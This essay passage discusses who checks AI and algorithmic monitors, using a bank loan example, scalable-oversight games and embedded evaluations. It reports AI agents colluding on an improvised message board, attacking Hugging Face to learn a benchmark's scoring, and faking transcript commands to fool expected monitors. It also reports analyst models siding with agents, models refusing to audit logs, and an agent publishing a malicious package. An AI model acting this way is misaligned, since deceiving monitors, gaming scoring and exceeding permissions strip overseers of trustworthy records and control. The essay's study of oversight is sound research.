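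Nobody knows the total number of violations in real loans, and a common way of estimating it can mislead. The method multiplies the number of violations one check catches by the number a second check catches, then divides by the number both catch. In the example with 50 invisible loans, each check catches 900 violations and about 853 are caught by both, so the estimate is 900 × 900 / 853, or about 950. The method assumes the checks' errors are independent, so it misses the 50 violations that neither check can detect, which would bring the total to 1,000.

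Gorbett and colleagues avoid that assumption by giving two models both a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they must have made an error together, and this can be detected even without knowing which sentence is true. But if both accept the false sentence and reject the true one, their answers contain no contradiction, so the method misses the error. To detect errors like that, the bank needs someone to compare a random sample of the loans that passed every check with records that none of the checks used.

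## Who checks the monitor, and who answers for it

The person who compares a sample of passed loans with outside records can also be careless or dishonest, so perhaps somebody should check them too. This leads to a regress, because any system that can do harm by failing needs a monitor, and a monitor can itself do harm by failing. No bank can employ infinitely many monitors, so either the chain ends with one that nobody checks or the monitors check one another in a circle.

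The first premise is too strong, because another check is worth having only if it prevents more damage than it costs. Suppose a bank's loan system makes 1,000 unlawful loans a year, each causing €2,000 of damage. A monitor that catches 900 of them prevents €1.8 million of damage. An audit that finds 80 of the remaining 100 prevents another €160,000, and a review of the audit that finds 16 of the last 20 prevents €32,000. If each check costs €50,000 a year, the bank should pay for the monitor and the audit but not the review.

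But the bank can do this calculation only if it knows how much each check catches, and nobody has checked the last one. The bank therefore needs some other reason to trust the last check, though the regress doesn't show that oversight is impossible. The usual reasons are that the last check is a person, that it is simple enough to prove correct, that the monitors check each other, or that an institution has to answer for it.

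### A person at the top

Lawmakers usually make a person the final check on an algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when these significantly affect them. Another fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

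Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve every output. Giving the clerk real discretion may not help, because people tend to defer to automated advice, even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite mistake and detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies that require "meaningful" oversight defines it, and one of their requirements is the power to overrule the algorithm, which those judges already had.

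This evidence is strong, but Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision. An auditor who spends a morning on ten suspicious files has a different job, and so does a credit officer who phones an applicant's employer and learns information the model didn't have. Results vary even at the moment of decision. Green cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

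Some recent work on AI models is more favourable to human review. Anthropic tested whether a pre-deployment audit could find three saboteur models. The company's automated auditor identified only one, but a person found evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning. Three models are too few to estimate a success rate, but it seems sensible to have software select the transcripts and a person judge them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, cites an experiment in which people and models answered questions better together than either did alone. It also cites research in which the benefit depended heavily on the task.

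A bank would therefore probably gain more from an officer who reads a few files thoroughly than from one who approves every decision. That officer would still need checking, because they can make mistakes too and see mostly what the software selects.

### Simpler and weaker overseers

A simple monitor, like the circuit breaker in the Etzionis' proposal for AI guardians, is a better place to end the chain of monitors when one is available. Engineers can prove that a program correctly compares every loan with five times the income figure it is given, so nobody needs to monitor its arithmetic. The proof doesn't show that the income figure is true or that five is the right multiple.

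Much of what AI agents do has no such test, so the overseer has to be another AI model. Developers might trust an older, weaker model more than a new one, but it may not be able to keep up with the agent it oversees. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in strength between it and the system it oversees.

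They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. Each model received a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general strength, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

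| Game | Guard's task | As models get stronger | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers must identify the one hidden enemy among them | both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | the judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | both roles improve, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
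| Wargames | stop a fictional AI from escaping | the Guard improves, the Houdini hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate has the best figure, but a judge could get 50% by tossing a coin. In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no better at deceiving the Guard, so the result is less discouraging than it looks.

These estimates already account for a chain of overseers, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply. Whether the chain helps depends on which role has the advantage when both models are equally strong. The following examples apply the paper's formula and assume that a point of general strength adds a point of skill in either role.

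| Guard's lead over an equally strong Houdini | Gap to bridge | One step | Two steps | Best chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 points | 1,000 points | 15% | 58% | 76%, with six steps |
| 200 points | 500 points | 15% | 18% | 18%, with two steps |
| −100 points | 200 points | 15% | 6% | 15%, with one step |

In the first row, a single Guard has to cover the whole 1,000-point gap. Its 700-point advantage leaves it 300 points behind, so it wins 15% of the time. With two steps, each Guard has to cover only 500 points, which puts it 200 points ahead. Each wins 76% of the time, and both win 58% of the time. In the last row, the Houdini has the advantage even against an equal, so each extra step only adds another chance for a Guard to lose.

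The percentages are rough. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and misbehaviour that a model learns through training may differ. They also tested single steps and calculated the results for chains from those, but an error at one step could make the next more likely to fail. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites similar findings by Kenton and colleagues that weak models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability became too large.

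Even a good chain of supervision has to begin with a model that somebody already trusts for reasons outside the chain. Its users also need to know whether each step succeeded before they let the next model supervise. In the games, a referee or a test determines who won, but a developer has no equivalent way to learn that the Guard has missed a backdoor.

### When AI investigates AI

If monitors check each other, none goes unchecked. This works best when each has evidence the others lack and nothing to gain by staying silent, but monitors built from similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* raises a further worry that an AI system might make its auditor less independent just by explaining its point of view. Something close to this happened in the largest public investigation of AI agents so far.

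In July 2026, OpenAI was running a benchmark in which agents had to break into software through a specified flaw. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

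The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their runs because they expected another AI model to read them. OpenAI had no such model in place. METR found faked commands in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied. These were obvious small-scale tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A monitor of such agents cannot rely on its log being true, because the agents may have helped to write it.

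Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts they studied ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged three million, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about a century to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The model use cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided it free, and METR took no payment.

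METR had three doubts about its AI analysts:

- **Mistakes.** One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two data sets. The investigators didn't notice the missing data for some time. They expect that other errors remain, since the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and people could check only some of them.
- **Bias.** Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analyst's account failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.
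- **Deception.** Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. METR saw no sign that its analysts lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But it also says that an investigation this large would not have been feasible in the time available without AI. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, points out that the analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied, and concludes that there is still no good way to oversee "swarms" of agents.

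The investigators could still test some things without trusting an analyst's overall judgement. To find out whether they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to the run that wrote it. They found that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the board's messages. Overseers can often check a small set of well-chosen facts like this even when there is too much material to verify in full.

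### How well AI auditors do

Measuring an auditor's reliability requires cases where people already know the answer. METR had published transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour, and Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests with newer models. When they allowed auditors to flag 5% of proper runs, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. Two of the newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the logs.

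Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The arithmetic shows why. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of misbehaviour, flags 5% of proper runs, and reads 100,000 runs of which 1% are bad. It flags 980 bad runs and 4,950 proper ones, so five out of six alarms are false. But someone who knows the two error rates can work backwards from the share of all runs flagged, *q* = 5.93%, to the share that are bad:

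(*q* − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.0093 / 0.93 = 1%.

This works without identifying which particular runs were bad, but it is sensitive to the error rates. If the auditor actually flags 5.5% of proper runs, the formula estimates that about 1.5% of runs are bad, which is about 50% too high. People therefore still have to label a sample of runs to measure the error rates, and repeat this when the agents or their tasks change.

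Reconstructing a whole incident is harder than labelling single runs. *How good are slop vestigators* tested models on message-board logs and scored them mostly on how many of the important findings they reported. Opus 5 had the highest average, 51.5%, but in most of its runs it refused partway through and handed over to an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had relied on, scored 48.6%.

### Institutions and embedded evaluators

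Green proposes replacing reliance on a human reviewer with *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify this in writing and show evidence that any human oversight it plans works. It would then publish the justification, and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process had approved it. If reviewers overrule the algorithm mostly in the wrong cases, the agency would have to discover this beforehand and couldn't offer the reviewers as a safeguard.

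A private bank has no voters, so its supervisory authority would have to give the approval. Authorities make mistakes too, but unlike programs, they have to give reasons that hostile readers can examine, and they answer to courts that can overturn their decisions and a parliament that can replace their leaders. This is probably the best available end to the regress, because the last check can be fallible as long as people who would benefit from finding its mistakes can challenge it.

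They need information to do so, and AI companies hold most of it. In September 2026, heads of leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and the danger also depends on whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to what they find.

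For such *embedded evaluations*, Apollo proposes that the developer state its claims about its safety measures and that outsiders working inside the company try to disprove them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this to monitors and sets out six claims. The first, coverage, is that monitors watch every place where the company uses agents internally. The second, capability, is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment, in which agents run outside the company's control. The third is that the monitors themselves are trusted, which matters because developers often build them from their own internal models.

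At a bank, an evaluator could test coverage by comparing the list of running agents with the list of monitored ones, and test capability by planting violations to see whether the monitor catches them. Trust is harder to test, because a monitor that would protect another model might behave perfectly until that situation arose. The proposal also leaves out containment, such as blocking an agent's actions, so a developer could satisfy all six claims and still be unable to stop the violations it detects.

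OpenAI and Apollo are trying a version of this. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether models try to subvert their developer's controls during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publish the conditions and limits of its work, so that readers can tell whether Apollo found nothing or was not allowed to look. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces similar access for a team from METR, which will publish its results. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

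Four months may be too short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

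METR's experience at OpenAI shows that even good access can fall far short. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs.

| What METR says investigators need | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
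| complete transcripts or working copies of the environment | about 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| interviews with staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| searches of the training data for similar incidents | nothing, since the causes in training were outside the agreed scope |
| ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | nothing, for the same reason |

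OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing else important without the report saying so. METR admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to enter has this problem even if nobody pays it, but a public authority with a legal right of entry wouldn't.

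### Work, decision and responsibility

When a bank delegates oversight to a program, it may hand over the work of reading the records, the decision about what to do, or the responsibility for the result. People who argue about delegation often treat these as one thing.

AI companies mostly say they delegate the work of monitoring and keep the decisions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this arrangement, in which monitors flag suspicious transcripts and people decide how to respond. But the monitor's output also determines which cases people never review. If a bank's monitor flags 20 of the day's 2,000 loans, a person decides about those 20, and the monitor's result is final for the other 1,980. METR was in a similar position with the incidents its analysts never reported to it. A bank can take back some of this decision by having officers read some unflagged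 files and by choosing the flagging threshold itself instead of accepting the supplier's default.

Responsibility can only move between people and organisations, because a program has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. Green worries that it moves downwards, because agencies and suppliers can blame the employee who approved the output. For example, a bank officer who gets 480 alarms in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. If the bank holds that officer responsible for a missed fraud, it is using them mainly to absorb blame, because the managers who set the workload determined how carefully anyone could read the alarms.

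### Who pays for a mistake

In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules on liability for harm caused by AI, but withdrew them in 2025. National law therefore decides most claims over a monitor's mistake. A customer would normally claim against the bank, which might then try to recover the money from the monitor's supplier.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When a monitor fails, who that is depends on why it failed.

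| Cause of the error | Who could probably have avoided it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| the log left out verified income | the bank |
| the program applied the rule wrongly | the monitor's supplier |
| an update to the loan model changed the log format without notice | the loan model's developer |
| the bank set a high threshold to save on reviewers | the bank |
| a reviewer with enough time ignored a clear alarm | the reviewer, though the bank would usually pay |

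The law also has to treat missed violations and wrongful blocks consistently, or it will distort the choice of threshold. In the earlier example of a monitor that read a million decisions, flagging 1% of proper decisions instead of 0.1% caught 14 more violations and raised about 9,000 more false alarms. Suppose the bank blocks every flagged loan and owes €10,000 for each violation it misses but nothing for a wrongful block. The stricter setting then saves the bank €140,000 in damages, not counting lost business, and wrongly turns away about 9,000 more applicants. If each of them could claim €100, the stricter setting would cost the bank about €900,000, and it would choose the other one.

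Insurers face the same uncertainty. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, describes a hacking exercise that a setup error had connected to the real internet. During the exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan such packages. Hinton also discusses whether a company's liability insurance would cover customers' lawsuits over unauthorised access by its AI agents, a question Erin Kenneally had raised a year earlier. An insurer that expects to pay such claims has a good reason to check the monitors before it sells the policy.

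### Contesting a verdict

The applicant in decision 4 understated their income, so the monitor wrongly flagged their loan. If the bank had blocked the payment, they could have corrected the mistake with a payslip, which had the information the monitor lacked. They would have needed to know that a monitor, not the lending model, had stopped the loan, and what rule it had applied. They would also have needed a reviewer with the authority to release the money who would look at the payslip instead of just running the monitor again, which would give the same answer.

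Many laws give people a right to ask for human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on the person already harmed, who may not know about the right or may get an answer too late. A bank could reduce the burden by sending every block that looks wrongful to an officer without waiting for a complaint, and by holding the offer open during the review.

It may also be unclear whether a monitor's verdict is a decision that anyone can contest. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a monitor's verdict that a bank almost always follows would probably count as one, even if an officer formally signs the refusal.

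Appeals are a useful check on the monitor, but they reveal only one kind of error. Applicants the monitor wrongly stops have reason to complain, but the borrower in decision 2 doesn't. If the bank adjusts its monitor only in response to successful appeals, it will keep making the monitor more lenient and miss more oversized loans. Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information for others to act on and don't guarantee accountability, and the same is true of appeals.
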